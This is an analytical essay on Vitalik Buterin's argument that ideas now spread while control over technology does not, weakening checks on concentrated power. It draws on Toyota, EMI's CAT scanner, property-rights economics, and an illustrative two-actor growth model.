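# Diffusion of ideas and diffusion of control as checks on concentrated power

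## The claim that ideas spread while control does not

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of what people need to use or make it, from those who have it first to others. It helps explain how poorer countries and smaller firms catch up, and why a lead in technology need not last. In *Balance of power*, an essay of 30 December 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished two kinds. Diffusion of ideas is the spread of knowledge about what a technology does and how it works. Diffusion of control is the spread of the power to change a technology and keep it running without its supplier's consent. Buterin thinks that ideas now probably spread faster than they used to, that control spreads less, and that this weakens an old check on the most powerful actor.

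In Toyota's early history, ideas and control spread together. In 1933 Kiichiro Toyoda opened an automotive division inside Toyoda Automatic Loom Works, and its engineers started by reverse-engineering a Chevrolet six-cylinder engine. Anyone who had the engine could work out its design, and nobody in America could switch it off. According to Toyota UK's *Toyota history*, the engineers also got more power out of the engine by improving the cylinder head and intake manifold. Wolfe, writing for the Automotive Hall of Fame, traces the car's chassis and electrical system to Ford and its styling to the Chrysler Airflow. The company had three prototypes by May 1935.

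Someone who pays for a hosted AI model gets much less. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the customer sends it text and receives text back. The customer may know a lot about how such models work and can start using this one within minutes, but cannot take it apart. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes hosted AI as something that companies let people use for a while, on the companies' terms. The post contrasts it with open weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, published so that others can run and alter the model themselves. It argues that an AI can be the user's property only in that form.

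Kleppmann (2021) made this point about cloud software in general, before the current AI models existed, in *It's time to say goodbye to the GPL*. He considered it bad to be unable to read or modify a program's source code, but much worse to lose access to all of one's data at a provider's whim, and Toyoda's engineers faced neither problem.

Two cases picked for contrast cannot establish a trend. Many machines in the 1930s were hard to copy, and anyone is free to change a lot of today's software. Buterin's claim is about the balance between the two, and he reaches it through an argument about size.

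### Why size matters, and what used to limit it

Economies of scale are advantages of size, such as when a factory makes each car more cheaply by making more of them. In *Beyond Public and Private*, Siddarth, Prewitt and Weyl observe that many benefits cost less to provide to many people at once than to one person at a time. Their examples include shipping networks, public health, digital infrastructure and scientific research. They argue that as technology advances, this becomes true of more goods, which is efficient but leaves more vital infrastructure open to private capture and monopoly.

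Buterin uses "economies of scale" in a stronger sense, to mean that an actor with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress. Low costs give a firm an advantage at one moment, and it may pass the savings on to its customers or pay them out to its owners. Progress adds to the resources the actor starts the next year with, so the advantage compounds.

Buterin had already set this out in July 2025, in a post about software licences headlined *When open source becomes mainstream, why do I abandon permissive licensing* in a translated copy. He explained why he had come to favour copyleft, a kind of licence that lets anyone reuse a work if they share what they build from it on the same terms. CryptoSlate, in *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*, notes his debt to the economist Glen Weyl, who co-wrote *Beyond Public and Private*. Buterin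 took the idea from Weyl that strict property rights concentrate power in industries where output rises proportionally more than the resources put in.

In the post's numerical example, an actor with twice a rival's resources has 2.02 times as much a year later. If the rival starts with 100 units and adds 5 during the year, a leader whose progress was proportional to its size would grow from 200 to 210, and the ratio would stay at 2. For the ratio to reach 2.02, the leader must end the year with 212.1 units against the rival's 105. It must therefore add 12.1 units, which is 2.42 times the rival's progress from twice the resources.

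One year of this makes little difference. If the leader gained one per cent on its rival every year, it would take about 70 years to go from twice the rival's size to four times. But under Buterin's assumption the yearly gain grows with the ratio, because a leader with three times its rival's resources has a larger growth advantage than a leader with twice. He therefore expects small initial differences to become enormous, whereas proportional growth would leave the ratio unchanged. The 2.02 figure is illustrative, and the example does not show how strong the effect is in any real industry.

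If that were all, some early empire or trading company would presumably own everything by now. Buterin gives a two-part explanation for why none does.

Diseconomies of scale are disadvantages that grow with size. People in a large organisation spend more of their time dealing with each other, since there are 45 pairs who might need to talk among 10 people and 4,950 among 100. Factions form, and head office is far from the places it is supposed to serve. Buterin's July post mentions that large organisations have had difficulty meeting local needs and are expensive to manage.

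Diffusion helps followers catch up with a leader that diseconomies are already slowing down. The July post lists several ways this happens. Skilled people change employers or emigrate and take what they know with them. Poor countries trade with rich ones and grow faster as they catch up. Industrial spies steal trade secrets. Reverse engineering, as in Toyota's case, is another channel. Most of these channels work without the leader's agreement, and a leader can't easily close all of them while still hiring people and selling things.

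### The argument in numbered premises

*Balance of power* combines these points to argue that the old limits are failing. The steps of its argument are below, with the conclusion last.

1. Size gives more than proportional progress, so leads widen unless something holds them back.
2. Two forces used to hold them back: diseconomies of scale and diffusion.
3. Faster technical progress strengthens the advantages of size.
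4. Automation weakens the costs of size.
5. Proprietary products spread the use of a technology without spreading the power to modify it.
6. So, without a remedy, power concentrates.

The remedies he has in mind are mostly ways of encouraging or compelling diffusion.

Buterin means the argument to cover companies, governments and mass movements, but it fits companies best because they sell products and can decide how far those products are open to inspection. The premise about proprietary products has little direct bearing on mass movements, which sell nothing a rival could take apart, so a worry about them has to rest on the advantages of size and on easier coordination. Governments fall somewhere in between. They keep some technologies secret, but many are also customers, and a state that runs its offices on a foreign firm's closed product is in much the same position as any other buyer.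 The July post reflects this mixture when it warns of lasting imbalances among companies and states.

In the July post, Buterin also explains why he thinks concentrated power is bad. He concedes that another actor's rise would not directly threaten anyone if everyone's rights were perfectly secure. But a very strong neighbour becomes dangerous when coercion is likely and hard to predict, and he thinks political instability within and between countries has made coercion more likely and harder to predict. He adds that governments have become less willing to regulate monopolies. Someone could accept all of the economics and still reject these political claims.

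Some people accept the economics but draw the opposite lesson, that the right actor should take the lead and keep it. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, disputes one version of this view. Scott Alexander had defended what he calls plan C, in which the AI companies that care most about safety build as long a lead as they can. The lead would let them pause near the point of danger, use the time to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

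Buterin objects that every contender believes itself to be the good one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that if several groups followed the plan, they would race one another, each treating the others' speed as a threat, while other countries and institutions came to depend on a handful of firms. He expresses only "medium confidence" in the post as a whole.

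That reply has some force against anyone who trusts a leader's intentions, but it is irrelevant to whether a lasting lead is likely, which the six steps are supposed to establish.

### How well the steps hold together

The premise about faster progress is the easiest to argue for. Suppose that a follower always takes two years to copy what the leader has. If the technology improves by 5 per cent a year, the leader's version is about 10 per cent better than the follower's. If it improves by 40 per cent a year, the leader's version is almost twice as good. But faster progress might also shorten the delay, for instance by giving followers better tools for copying. Whether the premise is true depends on whether progress speeds up by a larger proportion than the delay shrinks.

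Automation supports Buterin's argument less clearly than he allows. His July post argues briefly that management costs used to limit the size of organisations, and that digital technology now makes very large systems of control workable. That seems right as far as it goes, since an organisation that replaces a thousand clerks with software no longer has to supervise them, settle their quarrels or keep them from leaving for a competitor. But small actors can buy automation too. A firm of five people that could never afford a legal department, a translation office and a night shift may now have some version of each. Automation therefore supports his conclusion only if it helps large organisations more than small ones, and he gives no reason to think it does.

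The distinction between ideas and control depends on the premise about proprietary products, which Buterin supports only briefly. He argues, as in the Toyota story, that selling a product used to open it to inspection and reverse engineering, whereas sellers can now let customers use a product without opening it up in this way. He gives no data, such as counts of each kind of product or a comparison of how long rivals needed to copy a typical product in 1935 and today.

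Even if he is right about products, sealing them closes only one of several channels of diffusion. An engineer who leaves a cloud company takes her knowledge with her, and a spy has less use for a purchased copy than a rival manufacturer does. But sealing products may weaken trade as a channel, because a poor country can study the machines it imports but may learn little from a service it rents over the internet. The premise is therefore most convincing where followers learned mainly by studying what they had bought, and much less so where they learned by hiring.

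Buterin qualifies his claim that ideas now spread faster with the word "probably". Faster diffusion of ideas helps followers, so the claim counts against his conclusion. He grants this but argues that the loss of diffusion in control outweighs it. If he is wrong and ideas now spread more slowly than before, he has more reason to worry about concentration.

The premises give the direction of each effect but not its strength. The advantages of size grow, the costs of size shrink, one kind of diffusion weakens and another strengthens, but nobody can work out the net effect without knowing how large each change is. Buterin's July post nevertheless claimed that, given economies of scale, simple mathematics shows that some openness is the only way to keep one entity from controlling everything. That follows if diseconomies of scale are absent or too weak to matter. If they are strong enough, a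 leader would stop growing even with perfect secrecy, and Buterin lists them among the historical limits later in the same post.

The claim therefore depends mostly on what a follower needs in order to catch up. If knowing how a technology works is nearly enough, then faster diffusion of ideas should narrow the gap, and sealed products would inconvenience customers more than they would threaten the balance of power. But if a follower also needs the technology itself, in a form it can open and alter, ideas could reach everyone without narrowing the gap.

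## What separates knowing, using and controlling a technology

A follower that has heard of a technology may still be far from controlling it. To use it, the follower must understand how it works, acquire the skill to make or operate it, find the materials and money, and get permission. To control it, the follower must also be able to inspect and modify it, and to keep it running even if the supplier objects. Different people can block each step.

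| What the follower needs | What can block it | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To know that the technology exists | Secrecy, censorship, or not paying attention | The inventor, a government, or nobody |
| To understand how it works | Trade secrets, sealed products, too little background knowledge | The inventor, or nobody |
| Skill | No teacher and no chance to practise | Skilled people and their employers |
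| Materials and money | Scarcity, high prices, export bans | Owners of mines and factories, lenders, governments |
| Permission to use it | Patents, licences, safety rules | Patent holders, regulators, courts |
| To be able to inspect and change it | Technical locks, contract terms, hosting on the supplier's computers | The supplier, lawmakers |
| To be able to keep it running if the supplier objects | Dependence on the supplier's parts, updates or access codes | The supplier, or a government that can give it orders |

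Few people go through the steps in this order. Most phone users never learn how a phone works, and a country can own uranium for decades without being able to build a reactor. Diffusion of ideas covers knowing and understanding a technology, while diffusion of control covers changing it and keeping it running. Diffusion of control also depends on skill and materials, because a follower that is free to rebuild a machine can't do so without steel or engineers.

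### What people can copy and what they have to learn

The economist Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained why ideas can spread at so little cost by separating two properties of a good. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A design is non-rival, since any number of factories can work from the same drawing at once. Whether it is excludable depends on the law and technology. The owner of a computer program, for instance, can encrypt it or sue people who copy it.

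In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage. This is one source of the more than proportional returns that Buterin's argument starts from. A follower who gets the drawings saves the engineering hours but still needs the $10 million and the workers.

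Skill is different because it belongs to a particular person. Romer points out that someone who can add can't be in two places at once, and that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) gave a reason skills are hard to pass on. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a completely wrong idea of how she does it. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down.

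Polanyi argued that even when someone is taught to ride a bicycle, the pupil still has to discover something the teacher could not tell him. Researchers can film a skilled performance and identify some of its movements, but a learner who practises them one by one must also find the knack of combining them. Medical students likewise read lists of symptoms in textbooks, then have to learn at the bedside how to recognise the disease.

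In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, the economist David Teece writes that written knowledge is easy to send and therefore easy to steal, whereas know-how is hard to transfer unless the people who have it demonstrate it. So a leading company can publish a good deal and still hold competitors back by keeping its staff.

Some followers are also better prepared to learn than others. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms often build it as a by-product of their own research or manufacturing. Toyoda's engineers came from a company that made automatic looms, so they presumably knew a lot about machinery before they took the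 Chevrolet engine apart.

A firm can try to buy absorptive capacity by hiring experts or taking over another company. Cohen and Levinthal think this works only partly, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and problems, which new technical staff take a long time to learn. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may never catch up, a problem they call "lockout". The firm can no longer tell which new developments matter, so it has no reason to invest again, and by the time it notices what it has missed, investing costs more. They cite Robert Reich's worry that Monsanto had made an irreversible mistake by giving up one kind of silicon manufacturing, since each generation of the technology built on the one before.

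Cohen and Levinthal describe lockout as an extreme case. But even in a milder case, faster diffusion of ideas would mostly help followers that are already close behind. The others would fall further back even if no one kept secrets from them.

### Factories, repair shops and permission

Complementary assets are the other things needed to profit from an invention, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI invented it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not easily provide.

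Rivals could reverse-engineer the scanner once it was on the market. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had experience selling medical equipment and a reputation for good service. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In October 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention. That year the collapse of EMI's scanner business drove the company into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries.

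EMI controlled its scanner fully, in that it could inspect the machine, change it and build more without anyone's permission, but it still failed. Diffusion worked as Buterin expects, since followers studied EMI's product and caught up. But one follower, General Electric, was much larger than EMI. Diffusion can therefore increase concentration when a follower in one technology is already very large in related businesses.

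How much an owner of complementary assets can demand depends on how easily the inventor could go elsewhere. Shoemakers use mostly general-purpose equipment to make running shoes, so the inventor of a new shoe has many factories to choose from. Mazda's rotary engine and the specialised shops that repaired it depended on each other. If one company owns the only suitable factory or sales network and the invention is easy to copy, Teece thinks that company could end up with all the profit.

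Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, extends the point to software. The tools for deep learning, a way of training programs on examples, are often available to anyone as open-source software. To gain an advantage from these tools, a firm therefore needs something its competitors lack, such as a large amount of good data.

A follower with the skill and the equipment may still need permission. Patents are the most familiar barrier, but Teece notes that rivals can invent around many of them at modest cost, and that patents work best for new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions. Governments can also restrict who uses a technology. In 1977 the Carter administration began to require federal approval for spending on expensive medical equipment such as CAT scanners, which severely cut the number that hospitals could buy.

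### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Someone can have a technology and be allowed to use it while someone else decides what happens to it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, started from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, and the book then sells unexpectedly well. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control. They define owning an asset as having the right to decide everything about it that a contract has not explicitly given away.

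In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) shows what this right is worth. An electricity company builds a power plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine may be entitled to deliver high-ash coal. Because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive, the mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that foresees it might build halfway between several mines instead and accept higher transport costs.

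Suppliers had this kind of power over technology long before cloud software. Teece describes how petrochemical companies license a process to another firm and keep supplying the catalyst for it. The licensee could analyse the catalyst in a laboratory, but its most important properties come from its physical structure, and the analysis would not reveal how to produce that structure. If the licensee breaks the contract, the supplier can stop deliveries and the plant may have to close. The plant's owner could take apart everything in it, which the user of a hosted service cannot do, but would still depend on the supplier.

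Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, simplified ownership to one right, the right to exclude others from an asset. In their main example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a style of cooking that is worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer, and useless off the yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree before he can earn anything from his skill. An equal three-way split gives him 80, which is less than his training cost, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because the skipper is easy to replace. The two split the 240 equally, and the chef's 120 more than covers his training.

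The numbers assume equal splits and that nobody can sign a long-term contract in advance. But the example shows how weak diffusion of control could also slow the spread of skill, because people have less reason to learn a technology if its owner can shut them out of it later.

Holmström (1998), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that the Hart and Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This objection does not affect the idea that control means deciding whatever a contract leaves open.

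### Four hard cases

Suppose someone publishes a complete chip design and lets anyone use it. Anyone can then study and alter the design, and nobody can take it back. But a designer without a factory depends on a factory's owner, who decides whether to make the chips. This dependence would hardly matter if fifty factories could make them, but if only one could, its owner and any government that could give the owner orders would have most of the control.

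Free software, which anyone may study, change and share, is no use to a person who has no computer. By a strict reading of the definition, she has no control, because control is an ability and she can't run the software. Yet nobody is shutting her out, and a second-hand laptop would solve her problem. She lacks money, whereas the chip designer with only one possible factory depends on the goodwill of the factory's owner. The difference shrinks if she can only get a computer by renting one from a cloud company.

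After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, and physicists in many countries understood the principle. But they could not build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are very hard to produce, and governments that have them try to stop others from getting them. The idea spread widely but control did not, even though the technology was not hidden inside a sealed product.

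The owner of a locked phone can sell, lend or smash it, but she cannot install software that the maker has not approved. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* describes ownership as the right to use an asset in any way consistent with earlier contracts, custom and the law. If none of these forbids her to replace the software, she has the right to do so but not the ability. Grossman and Hart treat ownership and control as the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with this case.

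One solution is to treat the handset and the maker's power to approve software as two assets with different owners. Hart and Moore discuss a similar case, a yacht whose galley belongs to the chef and whose hull belongs to the skipper. Neither part is useful without the other, so each owner can demand better terms by threatening to withhold his part. They conclude that one person should own both. In their example, a chef who owns the whole yacht keeps all of the 240 his effort adds, instead of half.

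This is an argument against dividing control, but it does not favour the user, because the maker could end the division just as completely by owning both parts and renting out the phone. Economic theory can define control precisely without implying that more people should have it.

Control comes in degrees. One user can change a program's settings, another can write add-ons for it, and a third can rebuild the whole thing. If one person does at least as well as another at every step, and better at some step, everyone should agree that she has more control. Most comparisons are less clear. A shopkeeper who needs to take payments this afternoon may prefer a locked phone to free software with nothing to run it on. A defence ministry may prefer the free software, because many sellers can supply computers but only the phone's maker can approve the phone's software. The shopkeeper and the ministry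 can agree on these facts and still rank the phone and the free software differently.

Buterin's claim that control spreads less than it used to is hard to check. If free software and locked phones both become more common, people gain control in one way and lose it in another, and counting products won't show which matters more.

### Wealth, shareholders and strong buyers

Spreading control is different from spreading wealth. Hart and Moore distinguish the right to decide how an asset is used from the right to receive its profits. The two often go together, but a firm that only wants a share of another's profits can get it by contract, without gaining a say over the assets. A government could tax a dominant software company heavily and send every citizen a cheque, but the citizens would be no more able to change the software. Free software can give people that control without giving them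 money. Money does help when they lack an asset that many companies sell, such as a laptop.

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means used "control" in a different sense in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), where they argued that large American companies had so many small shareholders that managers were effectively in charge. This separation of ownership and control concerns who makes decisions inside a company, while diffusion of control concerns what customers and rivals can do with its technology. Shareholders could take back all their power from the managers without unlocking a single customer's phone.

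John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of countervailing power is closer to Buterin's concern. In *American Capitalism* (1952), Galbraith argued that power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other, as when workers form unions to face large employers, or retail chains grow big enough to bargain with large manufacturers. A big hospital group can push down the price of a scanner without being able to repair it. So countervailing power can limit a leader even if no technology spreads, a possibility that Buterin's account of the old limits leaves out. It works better if buyers can switch to other suppliers. A power plant near several mines can bargain harder than one near a single mine.

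### "Power to" and "power over"

"Power" can mean the ability to do something, such as build a scanner or repair a tractor ("power to"), or the ability to make other people do things or to stop them ("power over"). Hart and Moore show how one can lead to the other. A machine's owner has only the right to keep people from using it, but workers who need the machine will partly serve the owner's interests to keep using it. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) similarly argues that because nobody can buy or sell people's abilities, controlling physical assets becomes a way to influence the people who need them.

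Grossman and Hart argue that when one party gains control, another loses it. That is true of a single machine, since two people can't both have the final say over it. But a design is non-rival, so an owner who gives away a copy can still do everything with the design that they could before, except stop the recipient from using it. The recipient gains power to act, while the owner loses power over the recipient. Buterin wants more sharing of this kind.

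But giving people more power to act does not always reduce a supplier's power over them, which depends on how much more its service is worth to them than the next best alternative. Suppose a customer gets 100 a year from a service and could get 40 from the next best alternative. The supplier can demand up to 60 before the customer leaves. If the supplier improves the service so that it is worth 150, and the alternative is still worth 40, the customer can do more than before, but the supplier can demand up to 110. If the supplier also publishes the design, and the customer could get 120 by running its own copy, the supplier can demand only up to 30.

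When a licensee acquires a whole chemical plant but depends on a supplier for the catalyst, the supplier can now threaten to withhold it. Skilled people can have this kind of power too. Hart notes that a power plant would gain little from buying the coal mine if nobody could replace the mine's manager, because the manager could demand an enormous raise. A poor country that imports machines and learns to change them may be in a similar position if it depends on a few foreign engineers to do the work.

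Gaining control of a technology can also affect people who were not part of the exchange. When a government gets full control of surveillance software, the foreign company that made it can no longer switch it off, even if it objects to how the government uses it. This reduces the company's power over the government but also gives the government more power over its citizens.

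## How economies of scale and diffusion pull against each other

In Buterin's example, a lead of 2 to 1 grows to 2.02 to 1 in a year. The amount of diffusion needed to stop the lead from widening depends on how strong the scale advantages are, how fast everyone is growing and how far ahead the leader is.

### A model with two actors

A simple model shows how these fit together. It is only an illustration. It comes neither from Buterin nor from the economics literature, and nobody has fitted it to data. It has one leader, one follower and four quantities:

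- R is the leader's size divided by the follower's.
- g is the rate at which the follower would grow by its own efforts.
- e is the strength of scale advantages (not the base of natural logarithms).
- d is the rate of catching up.

The leader grows at g × R^e. If e is 0, size makes no difference and the leader also grows at g. If e is 0.5, a leader four times the follower's size grows twice as fast as the follower would alone. The follower grows at g plus d × ln R. The natural logarithm ln R is 0 when the two are equal, 0.69 at 2 to 1 and 2.3 at 10 to 1, so a follower gains more from copying when it is further behind, but not in proportion. Subtracting the follower's growth from the leader's gives the rate at which ln R changes:

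g(R^e − 1) − d ln R

The lead widens when this is positive and closes when it is negative.

Buterin's example fits different values of e, depending on how fast the follower grows. If the follower grows by 5 per cent a year, e must be about 0.28 for the lead to rise from 2 to 2.02. If it grows by 1 per cent, the leader must grow by about 2 per cent, and e must be about 1. In both cases, a catching-up rate of roughly 1.4 per cent would hold the lead at 2 to 1.

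When the lead is small, R^e − 1 is approximately e × ln R, and the expression reduces to (e × g − d) × ln R. A small lead therefore widens only if e × g is greater than d. With e at 0.5 and d at 2 per cent, small leads close if the follower's growth is below 4 per cent and widen if it is above that. Faster growth can therefore make leads widen even if the advantages of size stay the same, because it multiplies the existing advantage. Diffusion has to speed up to have the same effect as before. This is a more exact version of Buterin's premise about faster technical progress.

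Large leads can behave differently from small ones. The table uses g = 3 per cent and e = 0.5, with two possible rates of catching up.

| Lead | Leader's growth | Follower's growth if d = 2% | Follower's growth if d = 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 1 | 4.2% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| 3 to 1 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 to 1 | 6.0% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.5% | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| 40 to 1 | 19.0% | 10.4% | 17.8% |

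If d is 2 per cent, the follower grows slightly faster than the leader when the lead is 2 to 1, and slightly slower when it is 4 to 1. The tipping point is about 3 to 1, so smaller leads close and larger ones widen. If d is 4 per cent, the tipping point is about 31 to 1. Two industries with the same technology and the same rate of diffusion could therefore end up very different because one happened to start with a bigger lead.

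Near the tipping point, a lead changes slowly, so there is plenty of time for politics to intervene. With d at 2 per cent, a lead of 4 to 1 takes about 125 years to reach 8 to 1, and then only about 33 more to reach 16 to 1.

### Ideas multiplied by the ability to use them

The rate d combines the two kinds of diffusion. One way to separate them is to treat d as the rate at which ideas arrive, multiplied by the share the follower can act on.

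Suppose ideas used to arrive at 10 per cent a year and followers could use a share of 0.4, making d 4 per cent. Ideas then start to arrive at 20 per cent a year, but the usable share falls to 0.1. This cuts d to 2 per cent and lowers the tipping point from about 31 to 1 to about 3 to 1. A leader ten times the follower's size would have been losing ground before the change but would pull away after it, even though ideas now reach the follower sooner.

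These numbers produce Buterin's conclusion only because the usable share falls by three quarters. If it had halved, d would have stayed at 4 per cent. His argument therefore holds only if control has declined by a larger factor than the spread of ideas has improved. The usable share also depends on skill, so better-trained engineers could offset some of what followers lose when suppliers seal their products.

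Multiplying ideas by the ability to use them has a precedent in *Technology and Economic Development* (2026), where Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson model how firms in poorer countries adopt techniques from the world frontier. They multiply the inflow of techniques by the country's absorptive capacity. But they assume this form because it is convenient and plausible, so their model isn't evidence that the two really combine this way.

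Taken literally, multiplication means that ideas are worthless to a follower that can't act on any of them. But ideas can sometimes substitute for control. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, gives an example. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model spent more computation on each answer. Forethought argues that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors had their own engineers and computers and mostly needed to know which approach worked, so they didn't have to inspect o1 itself.

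This suggests splitting the usable share into what followers can rebuild from their own skill and what they can learn only by opening the product. Suppose that 0.3 of the original 0.4 came from skill and 0.1 from opened products. If sealing removes the 0.1 and ideas arrive twice as fast, d rises from 4 to 6 per cent, and followers are better off. If instead 0.1 came from skill and 0.3 from opened products, the same change lowers d to 2 per cent.

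### Growth that speeds up with size

Buterin made a related argument in an earlier interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. He said that if every AI grows exponentially, the existing ratios of power stay the same, but if the percentage growth rate itself rises over time (superexponential growth), a small lead increases. His worst case was a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic improvement that lets its discoverer find all the other improvements first. Diffusion would hardly matter then, because followers would have no time to copy anything.

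Forethought uses a hyperbolic curve for superexponential growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is an actor's starting size, t is time and k sets the speed. On this curve, an actor's growth rate is k times its current size, so an actor twice as large has twice the growth rate. This matches the case e = 1 without diffusion, except that g now rises as the follower grows.

With k = 0.02 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the leader initially grows at 4 per cent per period and the follower at 2 per cent. After 20 periods, the leader has reached size 10 and is growing at 20 per cent, while the follower has reached 1.67 and is growing at 3.3 per cent. The leader is now six times the follower's size, up from twice at the start. Five periods later the formula makes the leader infinitely large, so it can describe growth only for a limited time.

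With this kind of growth, the growth rate g keeps rising while the catch-up rate d stays fixed, so g eventually exceeds d. From then on, even a tiny lead widens.

Accelerating growth does not always widen a lead. If two actors both grow at 2 per cent this year, 4 per cent next year and 8 per cent the year after, their growth is superexponential but the ratio between their sizes stays the same. The lead widens only if each actor's growth rate depends on its own size. Forethought expects this feedback once AI can do both mental and physical work, because an economy could then turn output into more labour, and labour into more output, though it adds that most economists do not expect such AI to speed up growth significantly.

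### Older theories of catching up

Economists thought about followers long before this, and were often more optimistic. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a backward country need not repeat the history of an advanced one, and that its industry could grow at a different speed because it started late. Fishlow (2003), in a review of the book, explains that for Gerschenkron, latecomers found substitutes for what they lacked. England industrialised through free markets. Germany was short of capital and relied on large banks, while Russia was further behind and relied on the state. The more backward the country, the more it depended on borrowed technology and the faster its industry grew once growth began.

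In the model's terms, Gerschenkron's latecomers raised their usable share by building institutions. Fishlow objects that Gerschenkron gives too little attention to the interests competing to control the state, and that the many countries that failed to develop are not central to his theory.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, gives a reason why followers can grow faster than leaders. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year, a leader that replaces a 20-year-old machine, which was the best available when new, gets one that is about 50 per cent better. A follower whose machine is equally old but was already 20 years out of date when new gets one that is about 120 per cent better. These jumps get smaller as the follower modernises. Abramovitz thinks they also require "social capability", meaning technical competence and suitable institutions, though he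 admits that no one knows how to measure it. New opportunities push countries to reform their institutions, so the share of available ideas that a follower can use may gradually rise.

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) models how the technology in use catches up with the frontier, the best technology known. The technology in use improves at a rate proportional to the gap between the two, and education speeds up adoption. In the long run, the gap settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by the speed of adoption. If the frontier grows by 2 per cent and the speed of adoption is 4 per cent, the frontier ends up 50 per cent ahead of the technology in use. If the frontier's growth rises to 4 per cent, it ends up 100 per cent ahead.

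Faster progress therefore leaves followers further behind in this model too, but the gap does not keep growing. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result in their model. A country with low absorptive capacity stays poorer, but in the long run it grows as fast as the frontier, because falling further behind makes copying easier and speeds up its growth. In both models, the leader's size does not speed up growth at the frontier, and the benefits of copying increase without limit as the gap widens.

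*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares this kind of catching up with a version in which the benefits have a ceiling, perhaps because very distant technologies are hard to adopt. With a ceiling, a follower with too little education falls behind permanently. The choice matters a great deal for the two-actor model, so the next table keeps g = 3 per cent, e = 0.5 and d = 2 per cent, and changes only how the follower's gain depends on the lead.

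| Follower's gain from copying | Gain at 2 to 1 | Gain at 10 to 1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to the gap: d × (R − 1) | 2.0 points | 18.0 points | Every lead closes |
| Logarithmic: d × ln R | 1.4 points | 4.6 points | Leads above about 3 to 1 widen |
| With a ceiling: d × (1 − 1/R) | 1.0 point | 1.8 points | Leads above about 1.5 to 1 widen |

The tipping point at 3 to 1 is partly a result of using the logarithm. If gains were proportional to the gap, there would be no tipping point for these numbers. With weak diffusion, a small lead would still grow. If d were 1 per cent, it would reach 4 to 1 and stop there.

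Benhabib and Spiegel's data support the ceiling. They studied the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because they estimated the threshold from the same period, and they say it isn't a formal test. It also concerns countries with hardly any schooling, whereas Buterin worries that well-educated followers could fall behind too. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

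Akcigit and Ates (2021) argue in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* that weaker diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to laggards could be an important cause of the recent decline in business dynamism.

### Trade, limits to growth and the costs of size

The two-actor model has no trade. Suppose a leader's economy has a size of 40 and three followers have 20 each, so the leader is twice as large as any one of them. If the three trade freely with one another and share what they learn, they may grow like a single economy of 60, which would give them the scale advantage over the leader. Forethought raises this objection to its own argument and concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Trade with the leader makes the leader richer but also gives followers products to study.

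Growth also has no limit in the model. If technology has a ceiling, the leader slows down as it gets close, while followers can keep copying. An escape would then be temporary, but the lead could still last long enough for the leader to do something permanent with it.

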